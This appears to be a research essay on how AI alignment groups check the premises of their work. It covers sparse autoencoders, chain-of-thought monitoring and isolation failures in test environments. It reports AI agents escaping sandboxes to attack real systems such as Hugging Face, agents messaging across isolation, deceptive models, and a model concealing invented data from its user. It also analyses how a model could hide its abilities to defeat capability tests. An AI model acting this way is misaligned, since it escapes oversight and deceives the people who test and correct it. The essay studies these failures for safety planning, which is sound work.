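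Insiders can become more careful when they expect to justify their judgement to someone else. Kunda describes experiments by Philip Tetlock in which people who expected to justify their views relied less on first impressions when judging guilt in a simulated trial. In another study, people who expected this predicted others' answers to a personality test more accurately and were less overconfident. But telling people they would have to justify their views reduced bias only if they were told before seeing the evidence. In one study, people who expected to explain themselves made worse judgements because they gave more weight to irrelevant information.

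Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability encourage self-critical thinking. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also works best when the audience cares more about accuracy and how people reached their judgement than about which conclusion they reached. People who know what the audience thinks tend to shift towards its opinion, and people who have already committed themselves to a view tend to defend it.

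Many alignment groups would not meet these conditions. A group that explains its premises in a grant renewal has already committed itself, and it usually knows what the funder hopes to hear. A check at the start of an agenda, before anyone has published work supporting it, should therefore work better than the same check three years later. Reviewers could also keep their opinions private until the group has listed its premises, and judge how well the group reasons without rewarding optimism or pessimism. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, and no experiment has shown that this would work for a research agenda.

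### Rivals with a reason to attack

Advocates of a research agenda would rather not find a false premise in it, but supporters of a competing agenda have good reason to look for one. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that selfish motives can serve a scientific community well. A community often does better if some members work on a less promising theory, in case the favourite is wrong, and a desire for credit can lead them to do so.

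Suppose ten researchers choose between an approach with a 60% chance of working and one with a 20% chance, regardless of how many people work on each. If an approach succeeds, the people working on it share the credit equally. If all ten choose the better approach, each expects 6% of the full credit, while one who switched to the other would expect 20%. People have a reason to switch until eight remain on the first approach and two work on the second, so the group hedges even if nobody is modest or public-spirited.

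Kitcher was mainly concerned with how scientists divide their effort, so using rivals as critics extends his idea. It also depends on timely feedback about which approach works, which alignment research often lacks. In the example, credit goes to the approach that turns out to work. If nobody will know for ten years which one works, credit goes to whichever approach is most admired now, and all ten researchers may do best by joining it.

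Rivals can still expose each other's hidden premises by arguing. Yudkowsky and Christiano have made each other's assumptions about the first critical try much easier to see, though they still disagree after years of exchanges. But rivals are unlikely to attack a premise they both need. Two groups with different deception detectors may criticise each other's methods in detail without either asking whether a future model's internal signals will mean what they mean now.

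A rival's motives also bias the verdict, but toward rejection. Suppose a rival rejects 80% of a group's false premises and 50% of its sound ones. If each premise has a 30% chance of being false, and wrongly dropping a sound one does as much harm as keeping a false one, a group that accepted every rejection would be worse off than if it had ignored them all. The group does better to use the rival as a source of objections and let someone with no stake in either agenda weigh the replies. Such a person can be hard to find in a small field, although arguments are easier to judge than to invent.

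### The case for protecting a young programme

Constant criticism can also lead researchers to abandon a good idea before anyone has developed it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970) that scientists are often right to protect their central assumptions. He called these the "hard core" of a research programme, and the secondary assumptions around them a "protective belt" that researchers may change when a prediction fails.

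One of his examples is the chemist William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute it. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and kept the hypothesis. They were wrong about how to purify the elements, but in the twentieth century physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with weights close to 35 and 37. A strict reviewer in 1850 could have correctly reported that the evidence was against Prout, and chemists who acted on that report would have abandoned a largely correct idea.

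An alignment agenda in its second year may deserve similar patience. Its tools are immature, so a failed experiment may show only that someone built the tool badly. A group that re-examines its basic assumptions every month won't get far enough to learn whether they were sound.

Lakatos didn't think protection should last forever. He called a programme progressive if its changes led to new predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if its changes only accommodated results that others had found. When a candidate gene showed no consistent effect by itself, researchers could make a similar adjustment by suggesting that it mattered only for people under stress. The idea was reasonable and led to predictions that a larger sample could test, but Border and colleagues found no support for it either.

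Lakatos's criterion depends on feedback, so it is of limited use for premises about future systems. A deception-detection agenda could count as progressive for five years because its researchers correctly predict which present models their detector will work on, and still depend on a false premise about later models.

However, researchers can protect a premise and still write it down. Lakatos accepted that scientists may stick with a risky programme as long as they don't deceive themselves about the risk. A group could declare that it will assume for two years that its detector generalises, say in advance which results would make it reconsider sooner, and name someone outside the group to hold it to that deadline.

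## How long false premises in alignment work have lasted

The candidate-gene approach to depression lasted about two decades. People who want assumption checks in alignment research often suppose that errors in the field can last as long, because feedback takes years to arrive. Alignment research is now old enough to provide some cases that test this claim.

Two of the cases below are research premises. The first is that a tool called a sparse autoencoder would make a model's internal workings usefully readable, and the second is that people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The third, an operational premise, is that the environments where companies test their models had no connection to the internet. For each, it helps to separate three dates: when evidence against the premise first existed, when somebody noticed it, and when plans changed.

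### Sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. People can rarely interpret a single number in such a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers often train an SAE by minimising the sum of two penalties.

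Loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active latents

The reconstruction error is the difference between the original activations and those the SAE rebuilds from its latents. The constant λ sets how heavily training penalises using many latents at once. Researchers hoped each latent would match a concept people could understand, so that the latents would show what a model was representing.

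Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular in late 2023, after Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then spent much of 2024 on them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains that it saw SAEs as a possible path to an interpretable representation of any activation. But it judged its progress by how well an SAE traded reconstruction error against the number of active latents. That score improved, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team now thinks it learned little about its actual question in the first six months after Anthropic's study.

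*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* later showed how misleading such scores can be. It tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers already knew. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Real models may differ from artificial data, but a group tracking only the 71% score would not have known that most of the features were missing. Like the count of lines of code in the database example, the score was quick to obtain but barely depended on the premise.

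In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that did depend on it. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get round a model's refusals. They compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's activations. They expected a probe that used only a few SAE latents to pick up the concept itself and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and therefore to do better on unfamiliar prompts.

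The team trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were new to the probes. Some examples looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a nasty sentence in capital letters. The linear probe was almost perfect on these unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 latents fitted the familiar data well but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

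Smith and colleagues also gave a linear probe the SAE's reconstructions in place of the original activations. This lowered its score by about 0.002 on familiar test data, but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar prompts. The SAE apparently discarded information the probe needed to recognise harmful intent.

The comparison was a little unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. If the team had not removed this clue, the linear probe might have learned it too and then failed on new prompts. Smith and colleagues think they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

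The team wouldn't have changed its plans over one bad result on one task, but other groups were also reporting disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler methods on many datasets, and the SAE probes rarely did better. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because two DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both this study and DeepMind's. Other researchers had found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for removing knowledge from them.

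*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* acknowledges that the team behind the probing study "really wanted SAEs to win" and was tricked by promising early results. Each time the team worked hard to find a strong baseline, the SAEs' advantage disappeared. So researchers who want a premise to be true can still discover that it's false, at least if they set up a comparison that the favoured method can lose.

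It was harder to say which premise had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the model might use the relevant concepts, but the SAEs might have learned them poorly. Smith and colleagues became less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. Their evidence counted strongly against present SAEs as practical tools for this kind of task, but less strongly against the original hope.

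The team stopped giving priority to basic SAE research that March. Around the start of December it announced a larger change. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes this as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards work that researchers can check on today's models. The team now aims to have good evidence within two weeks of whether a direction is working.

The DeepMind team based part of its case for the change on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed that recognition by adjusting the model's activations directly, the rate rose to about 8%. The DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this easier, but they did no better than the simple adjustment.

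Some researchers defend SAEs by proposing a different use for them. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but argue that they are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. They think this distinction explains why some studies succeeded and others failed. The DeepMind team largely agrees, and cites work in which SAEs helped researchers extract a hidden goal from a model. That is a success, but a narrower one than producing a readable representation of any activation. Lakatos would have asked whether the revised claim predicts new successes or only explains past results.

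Readers also disagreed about what the team should have learned. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research around its expected impact, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another, who had been sceptical of this kind of interpretability for years, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed a culture of deferring to admired researchers. If the second commenter is right, some people had correctly doubted the approach well before 2025, but their doubts changed few people's plans.

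About a year and a half passed between the first enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the negative results. Researchers already had language models and linear probes during that time, so they didn't have to wait for a future system. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* notes that relatively few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard methods, and that most relied on measures such as reconstruction error. Much of the delay therefore came from what researchers chose to measure.

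### Monitoring a model's written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers can check these steps, usually with another AI system's help, for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. This works only if the written steps include the reasoning that matters. OpenAI released its first model of this kind in late 2024, so safety plans had not depended on that premise for long before people began to question it.

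In July 2025, a paper by researchers from several laboratories described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. So the people who relied on this premise had stated it in writing and acknowledged that it might stop being true.

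Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gave evidence that chain-of-thought monitorability was weakening. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. The technical document that accompanied the model called the loss of monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

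Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. The premise has therefore become less reliable but isn't plainly false, because a monitor may still catch a model that isn't trying to hide. However, developers would most need the monitor if a model were trying to hide.

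A design decision may be part of the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) relays a report that some of Astra's reasoning is no longer in ordinary language. Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the original report for causing undue alarm and disputed the extent of the change. If the report is even partly right, a developer can weaken its own safety premise while trying to make a model more efficient. Such a premise is vulnerable in Dewar's sense, but the developer could also shape it by choosing a different design.

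OpenAI could see the decline because it had assessed monitorability on successive models. In Assumption-Based Planning, a measure like this would be a signpost. A good signpost also needs a threshold, but OpenAI's overview gives no level of monitorability at which the company would stop relying on the chain of thought. Without a threshold, a developer could accept a series of small declines that each looked tolerable at the time.

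On 26 August 2026, a week before it published the overview, OpenAI responded to a security incident by promising far more computing power for chain-of-thought monitoring. In the overview, it extended monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools, but also stressed the need for ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. The extra monitoring makes OpenAI's safety more dependent on the premise, and the search for other methods is a hedge in case the premise fails.

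Monitoring also depends on how developers train their models. Anthropic avoids training on the chain of thought because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the chain of thought by accident, and it traced the error to several misconfigurations. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. The fault was an ordinary engineering mistake, and researchers could have debated for years whether written reasoning reflects a model's thinking without discovering it.

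### Test environments with internet access

To test how well a model can attack computer systems, developers run it in a closed environment with some of its usual safeguards switched off. This is safe only if the environment really is closed. An engineer can check that in an afternoon, unlike a claim about future models, so one might expect someone to find an error almost at once.

Anthropic began such cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025. In most of them, Anthropic's prompt told the model that it had no internet access. In July 2026 the company discovered that this was false in some environments run with an outside partner, Irregular, because the two companies had misunderstood each other. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access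 to real organisations' systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and they hadn't noticed either.

Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had just disclosed an incident of its own. It began the review on 23 July 2026 and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had searched the records of 141,006 runs and identified the three incidents. The evidence had been in those records for up to three months. In August, Anthropic identified a fourth incident, from January, in a set of records that the first search had missed, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

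The models had also accepted the false premise. During one run, Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet and correctly reasoned that its planned action would be wrong if so. It concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and never returned to the question. Anthropic's preliminary analysis lists motivated reasoning as one of two alignment failures behind the incidents, though the company is still investigating whether the models knowingly disregarded the signs.

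At OpenAI, by contrast, some people saw the evidence early. The company intended many of its training and testing environments to keep AI agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report describe the following events.

- On 12 May 2026, an agent left a message for other agents in a shared system.
- By 26 May, agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. Around the same time, an internal team observed both the messages and some of the access.
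- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 and 6 July, after an outage, security staff fixed several weaknesses. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
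- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity. It connected this with Hugging Face and began to contain it on 20 July.

Isolation had therefore failed at least 55 days before OpenAI contained the problem. The team's observation in late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The staff who repaired the system in early July fixed the known faults but did not recognise that the broader premise was false. Anthropic reports a similar weakness in its checks on training environments, where reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

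METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, has confirmed part of this account. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR worked from agents' messages and records that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and METR did not verify the company's own report, so OpenAI is the only source for the May dates, which determine how long the error lasted.

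Both companies then changed their procedures. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It now asks partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to tell a model not to access the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access, so that the prompt still applies and doesn't mislead the model if a connection turns out to be open.

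### Comparing the dates

| Premise | When work began to depend on it | Written down? | Evidence against it | Change of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs will make models' activations usefully readable | Late 2023 | As a general hope | February and March 2025 | March 2025 at DeepMind, with a wider change around 1 December |
| People can monitor a model through its written reasoning | Between late 2024 and mid-2025 | Yes, with a warning in July 2025 | Reported September 2026 | Partial: more monitoring, and a call for other methods |
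| OpenAI's test environments are isolated | Before May 2026 | As a design goal | May 2026, seen by one team that month | Some repairs in early July 2026, containment from 20 July |
| Anthropic's test environments are isolated | February 2025 at the earliest | Yes, in the prompts | January 2026, noticed from July | Evaluations stopped 23 July 2026, new rules by the end of August |

The two research premises met serious contrary evidence within about one to two years. That is slow compared with a monthly test, but much faster than the 51 months calculated for L in the earlier invented example. If L were 17 months, the check in that example would break even at a sensitivity of about 10%, up from 3%. If two-thirds of the work also kept its value, as some SAE research has, the break-even sensitivity would be about 29%. A check could still be worthwhile, but it would have to be considerably more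 sensitive than the earlier example suggested.

The operational premise also failed, and the error did not correct itself. It is easy to test whether an environment is closed, but neither company was testing this reliably enough, and Anthropic's error lasted about seven months. Comparisons between slow research and fast operations should therefore consider how often people check the results, as well as how soon the results exist.

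These false premises were not corrected sooner for different reasons. SAE researchers were tracking a score that hardly depended on their premise. At Anthropic, an outcome that would have revealed the error occurred, but nobody observed it. At OpenAI, people observed such an outcome, but the organisation did not connect it with the premise in time. Somebody needed to test the premise Anthropic had already put in every prompt; a longer list of assumptions would have helped little. The SAE researchers could have gained more from a check in which they asked which result would look different if their premise were false, because that question leads directly to a comparison with simpler methods.

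Monitorability was the only one of these premises that people had both stated as doubtful and measured from one model to the next. This is one case, and no one can say when researchers would have noticed the decline without the measurements. But it shows that researchers can track a premise about changing systems without waiting for a disaster to test it.

### Premises that cannot appear in the table

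The table lists only premises that somebody eventually found to be false or weakening. It can't include false premises that nobody has detected yet, so it makes errors look shorter-lived than they are.

Suppose researchers adopted 100 false premises three years ago, of which 50 take one year to expose and 50 take ten. Anyone who studies the record today will find only the first 50, which each lasted a year, but the average for all 100 is five and a half years. The record would look the same today if the other 50 took a century to expose.

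Anthropic's search shows the same problem on a small scale. In July the company had listed three incidents, none older than April, but had missed one that was older than the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has since widened its search to 481 million records and found no more. That is reassuring about this type of error, but only because investigators knew exactly what to look for.

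The table also covers only premises that people could test on systems that already existed, so it doesn't show how long an error about a model nobody has built would last. Even the SAE entry is incomplete in this respect, because an improved SAE might prove useful on future models, or might fail on them for reasons we can't discover by studying present models.

The record is also limited to errors that people disclosed publicly. One commenter thanked Nanda for explaining his team's change of direction, because "most people pivot quietly". When a group drops a premise without saying so, no one else can date the change. Very short-lived errors are missing too, since few researchers write up a mistaken idea they abandoned after a week. The table therefore leaves out errors at both ends of the range, and four entries from three companies can't support an estimate of the average duration.

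For a better estimate, researchers would need to list their premises when they adopt them and include those that have not been shown to be false. Medical researchers measure survival this way, counting patients who are still alive at the end of a study as well as those who have died. For alignment research, such a list could show how many assumptions that other work depends on had gone five years without an informative test, even though nobody could yet say which of them were false.

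## Applying an assumption check to an agenda that cannot yet be tested

A research group that cannot test a premise still has to decide how to act until it has evidence. In Assumption-Based Planning, the group does this by choosing signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Applying the whole method to one real premise shows how much these can help without a decisive test.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's technical plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI and states five core assumptions behind it. The fifth, approximate continuity, is that AI capabilities do not jump far between successive systems. This premise is suitable for an assumption check, and because the company has written its assumptions down, part of the first step is already done.

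### What depends on continuity

Shah and colleagues assume continuity, meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. They assume nothing about growth per year. If AI systems took over AI research and did ten times as much of it each month, capabilities could shoot up within weeks. The assumption could still hold, because research effort would have shot up too.

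Much of the plan depends on this premise. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, developers can test their methods on each one and discover flawed assumptions as they begin to matter. They can prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave far more powerful systems for later. They can also strengthen sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, before any model is able to copy itself out of one. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if progress became completely unpredictable, nobody could put adequate protections in place. A failure of continuity would do more damage than the failure of most other premises, because the group relies on continuity to find out whether those premises are false.

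Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate sudden improvements that are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Such improvements should be rare enough for developers to handle with reasonable effort, and each should affect a narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do. These conditions make the premise easier to check because they describe roughly what its failure would look like.

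Asking why the plan needs continuity also reveals two further premises. The first is that people will have enough time to respond. Capabilities could rise smoothly with research effort and still leave them only two weeks. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do more and more of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up as well. This helps only if the second premise holds, which is that AI speeds up safety research about as much as capabilities research. Chen and colleagues worried that it might not.

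The plan also depends on alignment failures developing gradually, which smooth growth in capabilities does not guarantee. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi relays an interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, which had come out less than a month earlier. OpenAI caught this by testing successive models, as Shah and colleagues would hope, but the case also shows that alignment can get worse between two closely related models. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) treat sudden jumps in capability and the early emergence of deception as separate ways for alignment techniques to fail. Evidence that the jumps are unlikely is therefore little evidence about whether deception will emerge early.

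### Whether the premise is vulnerable

Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for continuity relatively robust. They cite a historical search by Grace and colleagues (2021), which found that technologies rarely made more than a century's usual progress at once, though several had done so on at least one measure. Broad AI test scores have also been fairly predictable. Owen (2024) forecast them across a tenfold increase in computing power with an error of up to 20 percentage points, and Gadre and colleagues (2024) predicted average error across 17 tasks to within one point from runs that used a twentieth of the computing power.

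Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to over 90% in one step. Two examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task called Hindsight Neglect. Both steps involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power, so measurements at closer intervals might have shown a smoother rise.

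This evidence doesn't rule out surprises. With an error of 20 points, a model forecast to score 60% could score anywhere from 40% to 80%, which could be the difference between a tool that often fails and one that usually works. Some apparent jumps in performance disappear when researchers use a different measure, such as one that gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. But as Shah and colleagues point out, users often care about the measure that jumped. For example, code that is almost right may not run.

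They also discuss several ways the premise could fail. A new training method might start well above the existing trend. Reasoning might reach a level of coherence that unlocks many abilities together. They find this the most compelling argument for a future jump, but still expect its effect to be small. Someone outside the company might also find a much better way to use a model it already sells, suddenly giving users access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

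Shah and colleagues think a large jump is unlikely but do not rule it out, and they find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. That is enough to make the continuity assumption vulnerable in a plan that runs to 2030. Dewar and colleagues deliberately set the bar this low. The US Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe, and planners could imagine several ways for that to change. The disappearance of the Soviet threat, which is what happened, would not have seemed to them the most plausible.

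Dewar and colleagues collected such possibilities through an exercise that an alignment group could copy. They asked 16 experts to imagine having slept for 30 years and to guess the Army's role in the world they woke up to. Before answering, each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about that world. The questions showed which changes the experts thought were both possible and important. An alignment researcher who woke up three model generations from now might ask whether the best systems still learned the same way, or whether any model had astonished the people who trained it.

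### Signposts that a model can defeat

No experiment can settle in advance whether the next system will jump, so the group needs signs that a jump has become more likely or has begun. Dewar and colleagues require such signs, which they call signposts, to be unambiguous and genuine, and they prefer ones that are hard to misrepresent.

Lack of ambiguity is usually the harder condition to meet. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show this shift, and seven in a row might not either. Planners would have to decide how many interventions, weighed against contrary events, amounted to a clear sign. New weapons are easier to track because people can see them demonstrated and know roughly how long they then take to reach the field.

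Planners can sometimes make a political signpost specific by naming people whose appointment would signal a change, because an appointment is much easier to recognise than a change in the political mood. The oil company Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would be less profitable if Europe began buying much more Soviet gas. Shell's planners reasoned that these purchases would follow a loosening of political control in the Soviet Union, and they named people who might lead that loosening, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist who later became his chief adviser.

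The limits that Shah and colleagues place on tolerable surprises suggest some signposts for continuity. The thresholds below are only illustrative.

| Possible signpost | Why it would matter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A model beats its forecast on a broad set of tests by more than 20 points | The surprise would be larger than the forecasting errors Owen found | A model may score low on purpose |
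| A model goes from near zero to over 90% on several unrelated tasks in one generation | The jump would be both large and general | Widely spaced measurements can make steady growth look sudden |
| A new training method gets much more out of the same computing power in small experiments | Developers would have a warning before the large training run | The gain may disappear at larger scale, and rivals may keep theirs secret |
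| Users get a released model to do something its developer thought it could not do | Many people trying real tasks find abilities that tests miss | The warning comes after release |

The first signpost is unambiguous only if the group writes down a forecast before training. Otherwise people can decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

Misrepresentation is a worse problem here than in most planning. Dewar and colleagues describe an enemy who sends false messages and a bank robber with an unloaded gun. Both pretend to be stronger or better informed than they are, or to have different plans. An AI model could instead appear weaker than it is by recognising a test and hiding its abilities, which would make a real jump look like steady progress. The group has no neutral measure to use instead, because the test score is based on the model's own answers.

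Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model's abilities have jumped, and that the tests never raise a false alarm. If the model does its best on the tests, they would reveal a jump 80% of the time, so a normal score lowers the chance of a jump from 10% to about 2%. If a model that had jumped would hide it well enough for the tests to reveal it only 10% of the time, a normal score lowers the chance only to about 9%. The developer may be unable to tell which case it is in, since the score is the same in both and a model that has become much more capable has probably also become better at recognising tests.

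Models have already concealed things from their users. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. OpenAI stressed that its reports described individual cases and did not show how common such behaviour was. The cases are a good reason not to treat a model's account of its own work as a signpost, though they are not evidence that any model has hidden a jump in ability.

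A model can deliberately fail a hard problem it could solve, but it cannot produce a correct solution without some way to get one. Investigators can check whether it cheated or saw the answer in training. A group should therefore act on an unexpectedly high score and take limited comfort from a normal one. It should also prefer signs that do not depend on the model's cooperation, such as how quickly its text prediction improves during training.

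Developers can at least measure how well a signpost detects known problems. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and reviewers judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This tests the system's sensitivity, but only to failures that somebody had already noticed.

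### Shaping and hedging

A developer has some control over whether capabilities jump. It can take smaller steps from one model to the next, test each model at several points during training, and try new training methods on small models first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, and carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations instead.

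No developer can shape what its rivals do, or what outsiders discover about models already on sale. Dewar and colleagues found the same constraint for the Army, which could protect its lead in long-range weapons by spending more on research but had few ways to preserve its role in keeping world order. Developers would have to coordinate to shape the industry's pace. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, describes a proposal to set limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities and to require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would be and how a developer could pass it.

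To find hedges, the group has to imagine that continuity has already failed. Suppose a training run ends on a Friday and the model scores 35 points above forecast on nearly everything. The group would want a sandbox built for a much stronger model than it expected, someone with the authority to keep the model switched off over the weekend, and a list of earlier safety results it should no longer trust. It can arrange all three now, without knowing whether such a jump will happen.

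Hedges need not be expensive. Shell also planned for lower energy prices. It worked to cut the cost of its platform and, unlike its competitors, avoided paying high prices for other oil companies. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve. If resistance to shutdown became a serious problem, for instance, it would help to have another training method ready that made resistance less likely. The reserve method has to work in the conditions where the main one fails. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of them. If the main and reserve techniques both work only up to a certain level of capability, the reserve offers little protection against a jump past that level.

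A hedge can also interfere with a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to backing away from a wild animal to get a head start, which may provoke an attack that standing firm would have prevented. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by building systems to do safety research very quickly in an emergency, because those systems might also speed up capabilities research and make the emergency more likely.

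A group cannot plan for every combination of failures, since ten vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, combinations. Dewar and colleagues therefore advise planning for each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. One such combination is a jump in capabilities together with a model that hides its abilities, because the signposts meant to reveal the jump would then fail.

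### When to start preparing

Preparing for a failure takes time, and waiting for a clear sign of it may leave too little. Dewar and colleagues therefore work backwards from the earliest date an assumption could plausibly fail.

Latest start = T − D

Here T is the time until the earliest plausible failure, and D is the time the preparation takes. If a signpost gives an earlier warning, the organisation can begin then. Otherwise, it should begin when the time left equals D. The first two rows of the table are Dewar and colleagues' examples, and the third is an invented one for alignment.

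| Example | Earliest plausible failure (T) | Time to prepare (D) | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assumption with a long safe period | 25 years | 8 years | In 17 years |
| An assumption that needs slow preparation | 20 years | 20 years | Today |
| A jump in AI capabilities | 12 months | 18 months | Six months ago |

An assumption's urgency depends on how long preparation would take as well as on when it could fail, so the one that could fail sooner is not always more urgent. If the 20-year assumption needed only two years of preparation, planners could wait 18 years before starting, a year longer than they could wait with the assumption that is safe for 25.

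In the alignment example, suppose the group needs 18 months to build and test a sandbox that could hold a far more capable model, but such a model could plausibly exist in 12. Waiting for clearer evidence before starting would widen that six-month gap. The group could start at once and accept that the model might exist for six months before the sandbox is ready, or find a simpler sandbox that it could finish in 12 months.

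Unlike most of the Army's planners, a developer can also give itself more time, because it decides when to train its next model. If it delays the training run by six months, T increases from 12 months to 18, at least for its own systems. OpenAI did something like this in the summer of 2026. It said that its safeguards had to stay ahead of the risks from more capable models, and that it had temporarily slowed down to meet its own standards. Help Net Security reported that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs for OpenAI's Astra model stayed on hold until engineers could move them to better-protected environments. OpenAI made these changes after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it had begun preparing too late for that failure.

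The rule also implies that planners can safely wait for a signpost only if it would appear at least D before the failure, or if they could still act effectively afterwards. Two weeks' notice from a test is too short for an 18-month project, though it could be enough for something quick, such as stopping a training run. If a model might hide its abilities, the group should not rely on its test scores for warning and should schedule slow preparations by the calendar.

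Dewar and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit how far ahead planners have to look. The assumption that is safe for 25 years falls outside the planning horizon because nobody has to act on it for 17 years. If a group's slowest preparation takes 18 months, it can leave for a later review any premise that could not plausibly fail for three years.

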